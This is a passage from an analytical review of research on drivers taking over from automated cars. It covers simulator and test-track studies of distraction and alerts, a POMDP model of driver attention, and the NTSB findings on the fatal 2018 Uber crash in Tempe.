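| "Eating" cotton balls as popcorn | 81% | 79% | 6.2 s | 4.6 s |
| No task | – | – | 6.2 s | 3.9 s |

Drivers were especially likely to leave phone tasks running when they took over. Many started driving with the film still playing, or put the phone on the passenger seat with the Tetris music running and then kept glancing at it or reaching over to switch it off. Some drove with a pen in one hand or a bag of cotton balls in their lap, but most of those reading a magazine put it down. Nearly nine in ten UCL drivers were counted as not stopping Tetris, but that figure seems to include people who had left the game running on the seat without playing it.

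The Tetris results may differ between the laboratories because people took over in different ways. At UCL, they gained control as soon as they touched the pedals or turned the wheel. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to press a button. Having to declare themselves ready may have prompted them to deal with the phone first. If so, a car could perhaps get the same result by requiring a deliberate confirmation, though drivers would take over slightly later.

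According to the study's summary, phone users took over sooner because they hadn't stopped what they were doing. But its own averages show the opposite, with handheld Tetris producing the slowest takeovers at both sites.

### What the participants failed to notice

Drivers rarely checked their mirrors. Between the takeover request and the end of the drive, they looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds on average, at the speedometer for about 1.7 seconds, and at the rear-view and right-hand mirrors for about 0.6 seconds combined. Five drivers never looked in a mirror in any trial.

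Distraction explains little of this. People with no task looked in the mirrors for about 0.8 seconds when congestion cleared, but for only 0.5 seconds at the roadworks, no longer than the Tetris players did on average. The scenarios may partly explain why people looked so little. Participants were in the left-hand lane and had no need to leave it, and no cars were changing lanes around them, so there was little to see in the mirrors. It would still be sensible to check behind before slowing from 68 to 50 mph.

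Some drivers also missed or ignored the need to change speed. About 17% of participants at UCL and 10% at Loughborough did not reach the target speed within 30 seconds. When the congestion cleared, both phone tasks significantly delayed drivers compared with no task, while the magazine, the puzzles and the cotton balls did not. Timing began only after the driver had touched the controls, so this is the study's best evidence that a distractor task can impair understanding as well as reaction. The evidence is still indirect, because a driver fumbling with a phone would also have been slow to accelerate.

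The roadworks results are much less useful. The Department for Transport's report that watching a film, doing a puzzle and eating "popcorn" significantly delayed drivers in slowing down is based on comparing UCL with Loughborough, not distracted drivers with undistracted ones. At UCL, drivers with no task took 18.9 seconds to slow to 60 mph, longer than those doing any task except Tetris (19.0 seconds). At Loughborough, drivers with no task took 2.6 seconds. Such a large difference between undistracted groups is probably due more to the simulators than to the drivers.

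Steering was no more informative. The tasks had no significant effect on how many drivers strayed from their lane, but 57% of undistracted UCL drivers strayed at the roadworks. Some complained that the steering felt too light or too stiff. Nobody drove the simulator manually throughout for comparison, so poor control might have been due to lost awareness, an unfamiliar car or ordinary bad driving.

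Participants also did not rate their own awareness significantly lower after any of the tasks, though one said that after playing Tetris "you kind of forget where you are".

Some tasks were probably less absorbing than they would be in a real car. Magazine readers often flicked through the pictures and glanced at the road, apparently because they didn't trust the automation or thought they were supposed to keep watch. The longest automated drive lasted four minutes, and people met the same two situations repeatedly, so they may have known what the signs said without reading them. The study also excluded anyone who wore glasses, although switching from reading glasses to distance glasses could delay a takeover.

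### What the UK study recommends

The participants had deliberately vague instructions. The researchers' main recommendation is to tell drivers explicitly that a safe takeover means stopping the task completely, putting the object somewhere safe, checking the mirrors and working out what is going on before taking control.

The researchers also suggest that the car should display the reason for the request. Participants looked at the screen after the beep, presumably for an explanation, but it showed only an instruction to take control. A message such as "Roadworks ahead, slow to 50" would leave them less to work out, if the car knows the reason.

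Training might help too. The Department for Transport cites a 2020 experiment by Shaw, Large and Burnett, who taught drivers a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover". After being warned of a takeover, trained drivers spent 1.8 seconds glancing back at what they had been doing, compared with 11.2 seconds for drivers who had only read a manual. The department wants further research on whether tasks on built-in screens, which switch off automatically, are safer than tasks on phones. Drivers might still need time to stop thinking about the task after the screen goes blank.

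The study gives lawmakers a reasonable case against allowing phones that keep playing after the driver has taken over, but its evidence on magazines, food and drink is too weak to justify either allowing or banning them.

### Recognising a hazard without being told to act

A takeover request gives the driver a strong hint that something is wrong. To test whether drivers could work that out for themselves, Louw, Kountouriotis and colleagues (2015), in *Driver Inattention During Vehicle Automation*, used a less explicit signal. Thirty people in the Leeds driving simulator let the car drive itself along a motorway while a grey filter covered the view for 90 seconds at a time. Some drivers could still make out other vehicles, as if through light fog, which simulated reading an email while half aware of the road. The other drivers had a filter that blocked the view completely.

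When the fog lifted, the car beeped and a yellow symbol showed that the automation was "uncertain". Drivers then had to decide whether to step in. Three seconds later, in five of the seven events, the vehicle in front sped up or moved out of the way, so the driver could safely leave the automation on. In the other two, it braked sharply. Drivers who had been in heavy fog hit it more often and got closer to it than those who had been in light fog. Drivers in both conditions also responded more abruptly than when they had been driving manually all along.

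Drivers in heavy fog had no other task to stop, so their worse results suggest that missing a minute and a half of traffic is harmful in itself. A real distractor task adds the difficulty of switching away from it, although someone staring at a blank screen may also be more eager for the road to reappear than someone enjoying a film.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012), in *Highly Automated Driving, Secondary Task Performance, and Driver State*, also used the Leeds simulator, comparing manual and automated drives with and without a spoken guessing game based on Twenty Questions. Without the game, drivers dealt with critical incidents about equally well in both modes. They did worst when they had to retake control from the automation while playing the game. The effects of automation alone and conversation alone are therefore a poor guide to their combined effect.

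Vlakveld, van Nes and colleagues (2018) found that people in a simulated Level 3 car detected more potential hazards when they had longer to take over. This suggests that drivers use at least some of the extra time to recover their awareness.

How much time drivers need to take over depends on how recovery is measured. The Department for Transport also cites a 2014 study in which Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control, four times the standard transition period.

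### Watching the road but trusting the car

The failures described so far occurred because drivers did not look or had too little time to understand what they saw. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that some drivers crash even when they are watching.

Three experiments tested 106 drivers on a test track, in real cars with automation that was highly reliable but needed supervision. After about 30 minutes without incident, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer. Although researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

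These drivers perceived the hazard but made an error of projection: they expected the car to avoid it. They naturally expected this after the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, and that experience evidently influenced them more than the researchers' warnings. By the time they realized the car wasn't braking, it was too late to respond.

Some of these drivers might have judged that hitting a rubbish bag was safer than swerving, or assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track. The first explanation doesn't work for the stationary car, which few people would choose to hit. The test-track explanation is harder to rule out, but owners of a car that has driven them safely for months might feel just as protected.

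Driver-monitoring systems that check gaze or hands on the wheel would have classed these drivers as attentive. But attention to the road is not enough if the driver trusts the car to act, and no sensor in common use can detect what a driver expects the car to do. The magazine readers in the UK study may have been better protected in one respect, because they distrusted the car and so kept glancing at the road.

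The same mistake should be less likely after a takeover request, which signals to the driver that the car won't handle the situation alone. The mistake is most dangerous at Level 2, where the car may fail without warning.

### Whether the hazard matters more than the distraction

The experimental results in *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) seem to count against much of this. The type of hazard had a large effect on how drivers handled the car, while the distractor task had little effect.

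Thirty-eight drivers, aged 28 on average, each completed six simulated drives. In half of them, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped. In the others, a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the takeover request, drivers had no task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory test in which they kept track of items heard two steps earlier.

Drivers with no task took an average of 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. They dealt with the pedestrian 0.4 seconds faster during conversation and less than 0.1 seconds slower during the memory test, but either difference could easily be chance. The experiment could not rule out a real effect of 2 seconds in either direction.

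Azimi and colleagues argue that drivers keep adjusting to a moving pedestrian because it is hard to predict, while a stationary vehicle lets them settle on a plan. This is plausible, but the timing ended when the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard, and stopping for a person takes longer than steering past a car. Part of the difference in times therefore reflects the manoeuvre each situation required, regardless of what the driver understood.

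The larger limitation is that timing began only when the driver first moved the wheel or pedals, so someone who spent 4 seconds working out what was happening before touching the brake would score the same as someone who braked at once. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too coarsely to detect the 0.15-second delay that a phone conversation caused in earlier takeover experiments. The analysis also left out drives in which the driver did not clear the hazard in one of the accepted ways, which seems to exclude the worst failures.

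It is also unclear how distracted the drivers were. They rated drives with the memory test as less mentally demanding than drives with no task, and their skin showed fewer of the small electrical responses that usually accompany stress or effort. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching automation with nothing to do may itself be a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks because they were waiting for something to go wrong. If drivers neglected the tasks, the experiment is weak evidence about people who are absorbed in what they are doing.

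Both tasks left the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands free. A handheld phone occupies the eyes and at least one hand, and it may keep playing after the takeover, as it did for many people in the UK study. The results from Azimi and colleagues are therefore compatible with the evidence that handheld and visual tasks impair drivers most. They fit less well with the experiment by Merat and colleagues, in which a spoken game made takeovers worse.

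The effect of the hazard itself is easier to accept. The crashes in the Daimler simulator happened largely because the next lane was full, and the same drivers might have steered safely around the obstacle on an empty road. A distracted driver who makes the wrong choice may still avoid a crash when the hazard is easy, so experiments with easy hazards will tend to make distraction look harmless.

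## Using questions and alerts to restore attention before a hand-off

A car that asks for help only when it needs an answer must rely on whatever attention the driver is paying at that moment. Pant and colleagues tried to raise that attention beforehand by including attention queries among the car's questions in their browser game. These were about objects the car had already identified, and were meant to draw the player back to the road before the car needed a real answer. In the accompanying survey, 45 of 56 people wanted their car to ask such questions if this would help them respond faster and more accurately in a critical situation, but it is less clear that it would.

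### What an earlier question did for distracted players

Players doing arithmetic took an average of 2,172 ms to answer an environment query if the car had not asked about either of the previous two objects, and 2,018 ms if it had asked an attention query 10 seconds earlier. This 154 ms gain is about 7% of the response time, or two-fifths of the delay that the arithmetic caused. A car at 108 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time. An attention query 20 seconds earlier made no statistically significant difference, so any benefit had worn off by then or become too small to detect.

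The reported t-value of 3.24 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58 to 250 ms for the 154 ms difference. The technical report gives a small effect size (Cohen's d = 0.27), but the shorter version by Pant and colleagues gives 0.67, labeled as large. The smaller figure is almost certainly right, because the standard deviation of players' response times was about 544 ms, and 154 divided by 544 is 0.28. In the technical report, 0.67 is the effect of the arithmetic on correct answers, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

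Attention queries did not improve correctness (p = 0.796). Pant and colleagues attribute this to the game's timing, which allowed at most one question every 10 seconds. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect. Each player received about ten environment queries while doing arithmetic, and only about three of those came 10 seconds after an attention query. That gives about 130 answers across all players, of which about 14 would be failures at the average rate for distracted players. Even if the attention queries had halved the failures, the difference could have been mistaken for chance.

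Attention queries may not have helped undistracted players, and may even have slowed them. Over the whole game, with and without arithmetic, players took an average of 1,937 ms when a query came 10 seconds earlier and 1,926 ms when none did. If the two halves of the game count equally, players not doing arithmetic must have taken about 1,856 ms after a query and 1,680 ms without one. Pant and colleagues report no significant effect on undistracted players, so this apparent slowing may be due to chance. Still, it is some reason to design cars to question only distracted drivers.

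It's also uncertain whether the earlier question made players more aware of the driving task, as Pant and colleagues suggest. A player who has just answered a question has already looked at the legend and moved a finger to Q, W or E, which would speed up the next answer without any greater awareness of the road. That would help in a perception hand-off that uses the same keys, but not in a takeover.

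### A model of attention that the car cannot observe

To question drivers only when they are distracted, a car has to infer whether they are paying attention, which it can't observe directly. Pant and colleagues therefore built a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden.

In one model, the driver is either attentive or inattentive at any moment, but the car cannot directly observe which. It calculates how likely the driver is to be inattentive based only on whether, how soon and how correctly the driver has answered its questions, and uses that to decide whether to ask an attention query or wait.

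A query clock tracks how long a question has been on the screen. Pant and colleagues divided the 4 seconds allowed for an answer into three steps of 1.33 seconds. The clock reads 0 when there is no question, counts 1, 2, 3 during an attention query and −1, −2, −3 during an environment query. With two attention levels and seven clock readings, the model has 2 × 7 = 14 states.

| Part of the model | Symbol | Meaning here |
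|---|---|---|
| State | s = (l, t) | Attention level l (l₁ inattentive, l₂ attentive) and clock reading t from −3 to 3 |
| Action | a | No query, attention query or environment query |
| Observation | o | No response, correct answer or incorrect answer |
| Observation probability | O(o \| s, a) | How likely each response is in a given state |
| Transition probability | T(s′ \| s, a, o) | How likely the next state is to be s′ |
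| Reward | R(s, a, o) | How good or bad the outcome is |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future |

Suppose an inattentive driver is reading when the car needs to identify a sign. The state is (l₁, 0). When the car asks about the sign, the clock moves to −1. The state becomes (l₂, −1) if the question gets the driver's attention and (l₁, −1) if it doesn't. If the driver doesn't answer, the clock moves to −2. An answer resets the clock to 0, so the transition depends on the observation o as well as on the state and action. If the car needs information about the road while an attention query is on the screen, an environment query replaces the attention query.

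Pant and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the players' answers with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess, works out which hidden states would best explain the data, adjusts the probabilities to match and repeats. They started from a guess in which inattentive players answered later and made more mistakes, and questions tended to make players attentive. The algorithm often settles on a solution close to its starting guess, so the fitted model is weak evidence that questions raise attention.

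The fitted model made a stretch of the players' data about 11 times as likely as models with random probabilities did on average, and 4.6 times as likely as the best of ten random models did. But random models are a weak baseline. Comparing the fitted model with one that had only one attention level would have shown whether hidden attention was needed to explain the answers.

### How silence changes the car's estimate

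The car's belief is the probability it assigns to each state. After each step, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a, o) b(s) ÷ η

The sum over all the states s that the driver might have been in gives the probability of s′ before the new observation o′. The car multiplies this by how likely o′ would be in s′. Dividing by η makes the probabilities add up to 1.

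Here is an example with invented numbers. The car asks a question, and before the response it considers the driver equally likely to be attentive or inattentive. An inattentive driver stays silent during the first step with probability 0.6, an attentive one with probability 0.2. The driver says nothing. The probability of inattention is now

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

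If the driver had answered in the first step, it would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.33.

The question may also change the attention it is meant to measure. If it rouses an inattentive driver with probability 0.4 by the next step, and attentive drivers stay attentive, the probability of inattention drops from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 before the car observes anything else. So a driver who doesn't answer was probably inattentive a moment ago, but may well be paying attention by now.

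The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. Pant and colleagues estimated them from a few dozen people playing a simple game. In a real car, even an attentive driver might stay silent, for example because they are unsure what the object is. The model could also use other signals, such as where the driver is looking, but the game recorded none.

### What the simulated policies achieved

To find a good policy, or rule for when to ask an attention query, Pant and colleagues had to assign a reward to each outcome. A correct answer to an environment query adds 0.95 in the first step, about 0.90 in the second and 0.86 in the third. A wrong answer subtracts 2, and the total doesn't change if the driver doesn't answer. (Both versions of the paper print the penalty as −2 in a formula that already has a minus sign, presumably by mistake.) Asking an attention query subtracts 0.01, and a correct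 answer adds it back. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each reward counts 1% less for every step it lies in the future.

They then used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They seem to have calculated the best action as if the car knew the driver's attention level, and only then applied the car's belief about it. In a policy found this way, a question's value comes mostly from making the driver attentive, and little comes from what the answer would reveal about the driver.

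Pant and colleagues compared the learned policy with three others in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps. With the random policy, the car had a 50% chance of asking at each step. With the belief-based policy, it asked when the estimated probability of inattention was at least 0.1 higher than that of attention.

| Policy | Correct answers to environment queries | Attention queries per environment query | Mean response time in steps |
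|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 98.2% | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| No attention queries | 92.8% | 0 | 1.57 |
| Random | 95.4% | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Belief-based | 95.9% | 2.9 | 1.54 |

The learned policy cut failures from 7.2% to 1.8% of environment queries and used fewer attention queries than the other two policies that asked them. But the fitted model, not human drivers, generated the answers, and Pant and colleagues had derived the policy from that same model. The simulation therefore tests whether the policy suits the model, not whether it would help a driver.

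The simulated benefits also differ from those in the game. Distracted players answered 154 ms sooner after an attention query but no more accurately. In the simulation, accuracy improved by 5.4 percentage points, but the learned policy shortened response time by only 0.01 steps, or about 13 ms. Modelling attention as a single hidden level may be too simple. If the earlier question mainly helped players find the keys, for example, it would speed up their answers without making them better at recognising objects. Pant and colleagues planned a further experiment in which people would play with the policies running.

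### What the simulation leaves out

To learn a policy, Pant and colleagues assumed that the car needs a real answer with the same probability p at every step. This let them average over the environment queries, which the policy can't control:

Tₚ(s′ | s, a, o) = p × T(s′ | s, environment query, o) + (1 − p) × T(s′ | s, a, o)

On a real road, a car might need no help for an hour and then need several answers during a single minute of roadworks. The best time for an attention query would be just before the roadworks, but in a model with a constant p, trouble is equally likely at every moment.

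The simulated car also needed help very often. The learned policy earned an average of 15.52 per run, and a correct answer earns at most 0.95, so runs must have averaged at least 16 environment queries. A run represents 133 seconds, so there was about one query every 8 seconds, compared with one every 30 seconds in the game. Pant and colleagues tested a policy learned with p = 0.3 at values of p from 0.1 to 0.5, and it earned nearly as much as policies learned for those values. But even at p = 0.1, the car needs help about every 13 seconds. If a car needs real answers only a few times a journey, the effect of most attention queries will have worn off long before it needs the next answer.

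Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to frequent alerts that turn out not to matter. In the model, the hundredth question is as likely to make a driver attentive as the first. A penalty of 0.01 per question is meant to discourage the car from asking too many, but a correct answer cancels it, so the car incurs almost no penalty for questioning a driver who keeps answering correctly.

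Replacing an attention query with an environment query is easy on a screen but may be harder for the driver. A driver who has started to choose an answer about one object may not be able to abandon it at once, and could give that answer to the new question. This never happened in the game because the questions were 10 seconds apart.

### How drivers respond to repeated prompts

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, tested repeated prompts in real cars for NHTSA. Fifty-six people rode in a Level 2 car on a test track for three one-hour sessions while writing emails, entering addresses and looking things up on a tablet. The car prompted one group whenever they had looked away from the road for 2 seconds and another whenever they had looked away for 7. A third group got no prompts. Each prompt started as a light.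 If the person didn't respond, the car added a seat vibration after 5 seconds and a sound after another 5.

People looked at the road more after a 7-second prompt than just before it. The 2-second prompts produced no such rise, but the group that received them watched the road most overall, probably because the prompts came before people became absorbed in the tablet. Measuring attention only immediately before and after each prompt would have made the more effective schedule look ineffective.

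Participants took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond to the prompts in the first session and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Some ignored the light and waited for the vibration. Blanco and colleagues suggest that responses slowed because the prompts did not signal any fault that needed correcting, which is also true of attention queries. Tiredness after three hours on a test track may also have contributed. Nobody had told the participants what triggered the prompts, and some may have looked up mainly to find out what was wrong. That curiosity would presumably fade in a car they owned.

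Even with prompts, drivers also need a warning when something goes wrong. In the same experiment, the car sometimes drifted out of its lane. The experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 people to take control when the car gave no alert, but only 1 of 54 when a light and a seat vibration accompanied the drift.

### Which signals distracted drivers notice

In another of the track experiments, Blanco and colleagues varied the alert. Twenty-five people doing similar tablet tasks took an average of 1.3 seconds to regain control when a light came with a seat vibration, and 4.8 seconds when the light came alone. Without the vibration, people took 2.9 seconds to respond to an urgent red light and 6.3 seconds to respond to a cautionary yellow one, which some missed. With the vibration, they responded as fast to the cautionary alert as to the urgent one.

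This saving of 3.5 seconds is more than twenty times the gain from an attention query in the Berkeley game. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one comes from taking hold of a car and the other from pressing a key. But the Berkeley questions appeared only on the screen, which is the weakest kind of signal for someone looking elsewhere. Adding a vibration to the question might remove some of the delay that Pant and colleagues attribute to inattention, without a model of the driver's mind.

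However, a vibration only solves the problem of getting drivers to notice the alert. These alerts came when nothing was wrong or just as the car began to drift, so taking the wheel was always the right response. The experiment therefore could not show whether people who responded in 1.3 seconds knew what was around them.

Blanco and colleagues also warn that people may find frequent sounds and vibrations annoying enough to avoid buying cars that use them. A car could reserve vibration for takeover requests and use a light for routine prompts, but the drivers who most need prompting are the most likely to miss a light.

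### Giving notice well ahead

Earlier notice lets drivers leave a task gradually, but it also lets them carry on with it. In the Level 3 experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 25 people could use a tablet as they liked. They took over in 2.3 seconds on average when an urgent alert told them to turn the automation off now, and in 17.0 seconds when a staged alert began by telling them to prepare for manual control and showed a countdown. All of them took over before the staged alert reached its third stage, so the slower response was reasonable given the message. But a designer who wants drivers to spend the extra time studying the road should ask them to do that, because "prepare" leaves them free to carry on with another task.

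In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen measured how drivers use advance notice of a hand-off. Twenty-four people in a simulator let the car drive itself, sometimes while transcribing a video or filling in a calendar on a phone. One second before the car handed over control, a voice announced that the automation was off. In some conditions, beeps began 20 seconds before this announcement, either in three bursts or as a pulse that grew steadily faster.

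Distracted drivers looked at the road for 23% of those 20 seconds without the beeps, 49% with the bursts and 54% with the quickening pulse. The pulse also made them stop using the phone about twice as soon as with no early alert. Drivers with no phone task watched the road most of the time anyway, and the beeps made no significant difference to them.

However, in drives with early alerts, distracted drivers looked at the road only 4% to 5% of the time before the beeps started, compared with 9% in drives without early alerts. Drivers who expected a warning evidently felt less need to check the road themselves, which would be dangerous if the car failed without giving one.

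The table shows how the handovers went, with distracted and undistracted drivers combined.

| Early alert | First response later than 0.6 s | Handovers with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 13 of 96 |
| Three bursts | 5 of 48 | 13 of 96 |
| Quickening pulse | 2 of 48 | 8 of 96 |

Late responses became rarer, and distracted drivers slowed down sooner. But unsafe behaviour, such as hitting something or swerving into the oncoming lane, showed no clear pattern. It was no more common with the phone task (16 cases) than without it (18), so distraction can't have been the main cause. Of the 34 cases, 23 involved a dog running across the road. Choosing whether to brake or steer around it was evidently hard even for drivers who had been watching.

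The method also can't give early alerts for sudden events such as the dog running out. At the simulated car's speed, 20 seconds is about 400 metres, and no car could predict that from so far away. Early alerts suit foreseeable events such as roadworks, but drivers already have the most time to prepare for those.

Twelve drivers preferred the quickening pulse and twelve preferred the bursts. More drivers found the pulse annoying and disruptive, although it performed at least as well as the bursts on most measures.

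### Telling drivers what to expect

An alert can also carry information about the road. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, tried to convey this information without interrupting the driver. Students played Fruit Ninja, a phone game, while a simulated Level 4 car drove itself. Half wore an armband that vibrated in a different pattern for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a closed road.

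Students with the armband identified 4.33 of the five situations on average, compared with 3.25 for those without it. Their game scores were no worse, and most did not find the vibrations disruptive. But the simulator screen went blank 20 seconds before each situation, so the students with the armband were largely reporting the meaning of a code they had spent 10 minutes learning. They did worst on roadworks, whose vibration pattern was easy to confuse with the one for an animal.

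They also looked up from the game only 36 times on average, compared with 134 times for the others. Over 16 minutes of driving, that is about once every 26 seconds instead of every 7. Pandey counts this as a success, since the vibrations gave people the information without making them look. It would be a drawback if the car then needed them to drive, because a driver who knows only that there is an animal ahead doesn't know exactly where it is or whether there is a car alongside. In the Daimler simulator, the drivers who had looked up least crashed most. Nobody in Pandey's experiment had to take over, so it can't show whether the vibrations would have made up for looking up less often.

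A takeover request can instead specify what the driver has to do. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos of a car driving and press keys to change its speed or lane. Some cues indicated which of the two tasks was coming, and others indicated only that a task was coming. People responded in 585 ms after an informative cue and 628 ms after a vague one. Error rates stayed below 1% with both, which left almost no room for the informative cue to improve accuracy.

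In half the trials, a word puzzle interrupted people between the cue and the driving task, much as a ringing phone might interrupt a takeover. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that an interruption could make an informative cue a disadvantage, because people suppress the task they have prepared in order to do the other one. The informative cue still helped, but its advantage shrank from 50 to 37 ms. People had to finish the puzzle before responding to the car, whereas a sensible driver would not finish a phone call first.

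A gain of about 40 ms makes little difference on the road. Knowing the reason for a request might help more in a real takeover, where the driver has to search the scene for the problem, than in a task with two options and a symbol showing what to do. The UK researchers' suggestion that cars display the reason therefore remains plausible, but Berger and colleagues' experiment does not test it.

### Adapting the request to the driver

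The best signal depends on what the driver is doing and on the road, so a car could choose its signal to suit both. *Your Interface, Your Control* develops this idea from two simulator studies. One gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, and the other compared head-up and head-down displays in a group of 29. The researchers varied the surroundings and the distractor task, and recorded eye movements and brain activity as well as driving.

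Their proposals include longer time budgets and head-up displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter time budgets and head-down displays for hazards in simple ones. The proposal for hazards is surprising because the researchers cite earlier studies in which drivers reacted faster to events on the road with head-up displays than with head-down ones, and a fast reaction matters most when there is a hazard. Delaying a request to make it feel urgent could also make drivers respond sooner but manoeuvre worse, as in the experiment by Gold and colleagues.

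The general principle that context matters has better support. An earlier experiment that the researchers discuss found that drivers responded quickly to urgent cues on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent cues than to non-urgent ones. One fixed signal would therefore be a poor choice for both. However, the two studies compared fixed settings and did not test a car that switched between them, so they do not show that adapting the signal works better than using one good signal consistently. A driver who has learned to expect a request in one place may also be slower to find it in another.

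An adaptive car also has to detect the driver's state correctly. If it classifies someone staring blankly at the road as attentive, it may give a gentler or later request than the default for all drivers.

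## Fatal crashes in which the person at the wheel responded too late

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road while the person in the driver's seat was looking down towards a phone. The vehicle had a camera pointed at that person, but no system analysed the pictures during the drive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

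The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with experimental software that did all the driving on a fixed 11-mile route. Uber was aiming for something like Level 4, but the software was unfinished, so an employee had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber told these employees to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. In practice, they had much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

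### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian; classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
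| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's path; held back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
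| About 1 | – | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Began to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | – |
| 0.7 after | – | Braked |

The evidence in this case shows that the operator was distracted. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the route, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

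### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was still about 107 metres away, but the software failed to recognise what she was. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

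When the software finally predicted a collision, it suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber designed this delay because false alarms could have made the vehicle brake violently. The operator got no signal when the delay began. When it ended, braking within the software's limit of 0.71 g could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not programmed the vehicle to brake hard just to lessen an impact.

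The operator was thus expected to step in when the system failed, but the vehicle did not warn her of the failure until 0.2 seconds before impact. It never prompted her to identify anything. Operators could use the tablet to report odd events to Uber's engineers, but not to identify objects for the software.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or 2.1 seconds before impact, would have stopped the SUV in time. That deadline looks too early. The SUV would take 2.1 seconds to stop, but while braking it would cover only about half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. At the 0.92 g that police measured there, stopping from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, which the SUV covered in roughly 1.1 seconds. The operator looked up about a second before impact, so even by this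 later deadline she was just too late to stop.

### Whether a question would have left enough time

Suppose the SUV had asked "What is this object?" as soon as its radar detected the object, 5.6 seconds before impact. With its own limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up, the SUV needed about 41 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact.

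The distracted players in the Berkeley game took 2.17 seconds on average to press a key. A response that fast would have come 3.4 seconds before impact, with more than a second to spare. At Ulm, people playing a phone game took 3.97 seconds to tap a label, which would have left 1.6 seconds, enough to slow down but not to stop within those limits. People in ORIAS took 5.86 seconds to name a sign, so their response would have come after impact.

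About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator heard a warning that the automation was disengaging and took control 3 seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert at first detection, she would have had control 2.6 seconds before impact. But the earlier takeover was a single routine event, and nobody knows whether she would have understood what she saw when she looked up.

There was also no obvious trigger for the software to question the driver at first detection, because the radar had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. The "unknown object" label came 0.4 seconds later. Asking about every object whose label changed might have caused alarm fatigue.

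A still picture or live video on the tablet would have helped little. In the recording from the software's forward camera, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the recordings suggest, so the operator would have had to look through the windscreen to see her sooner. The SUV was also coming out of a curve, where the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might not have noticed her at first. A question that showed where to look could have helped the operator notice her.

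A correct answer from the operator might have helped the software predict that the pedestrian would cross mid-block. It could make that prediction if it continuously classified someone as a pedestrian and could measure their movement. If the operator's answer had fixed the label, the software would have stopped discarding the pedestrian's history. There might then have been enough time, but only if the operator, who had just looked down at a television show, had answered quickly and correctly.

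### How far the operator was to blame

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to supervise a system less closely because it usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not decide legal liability.

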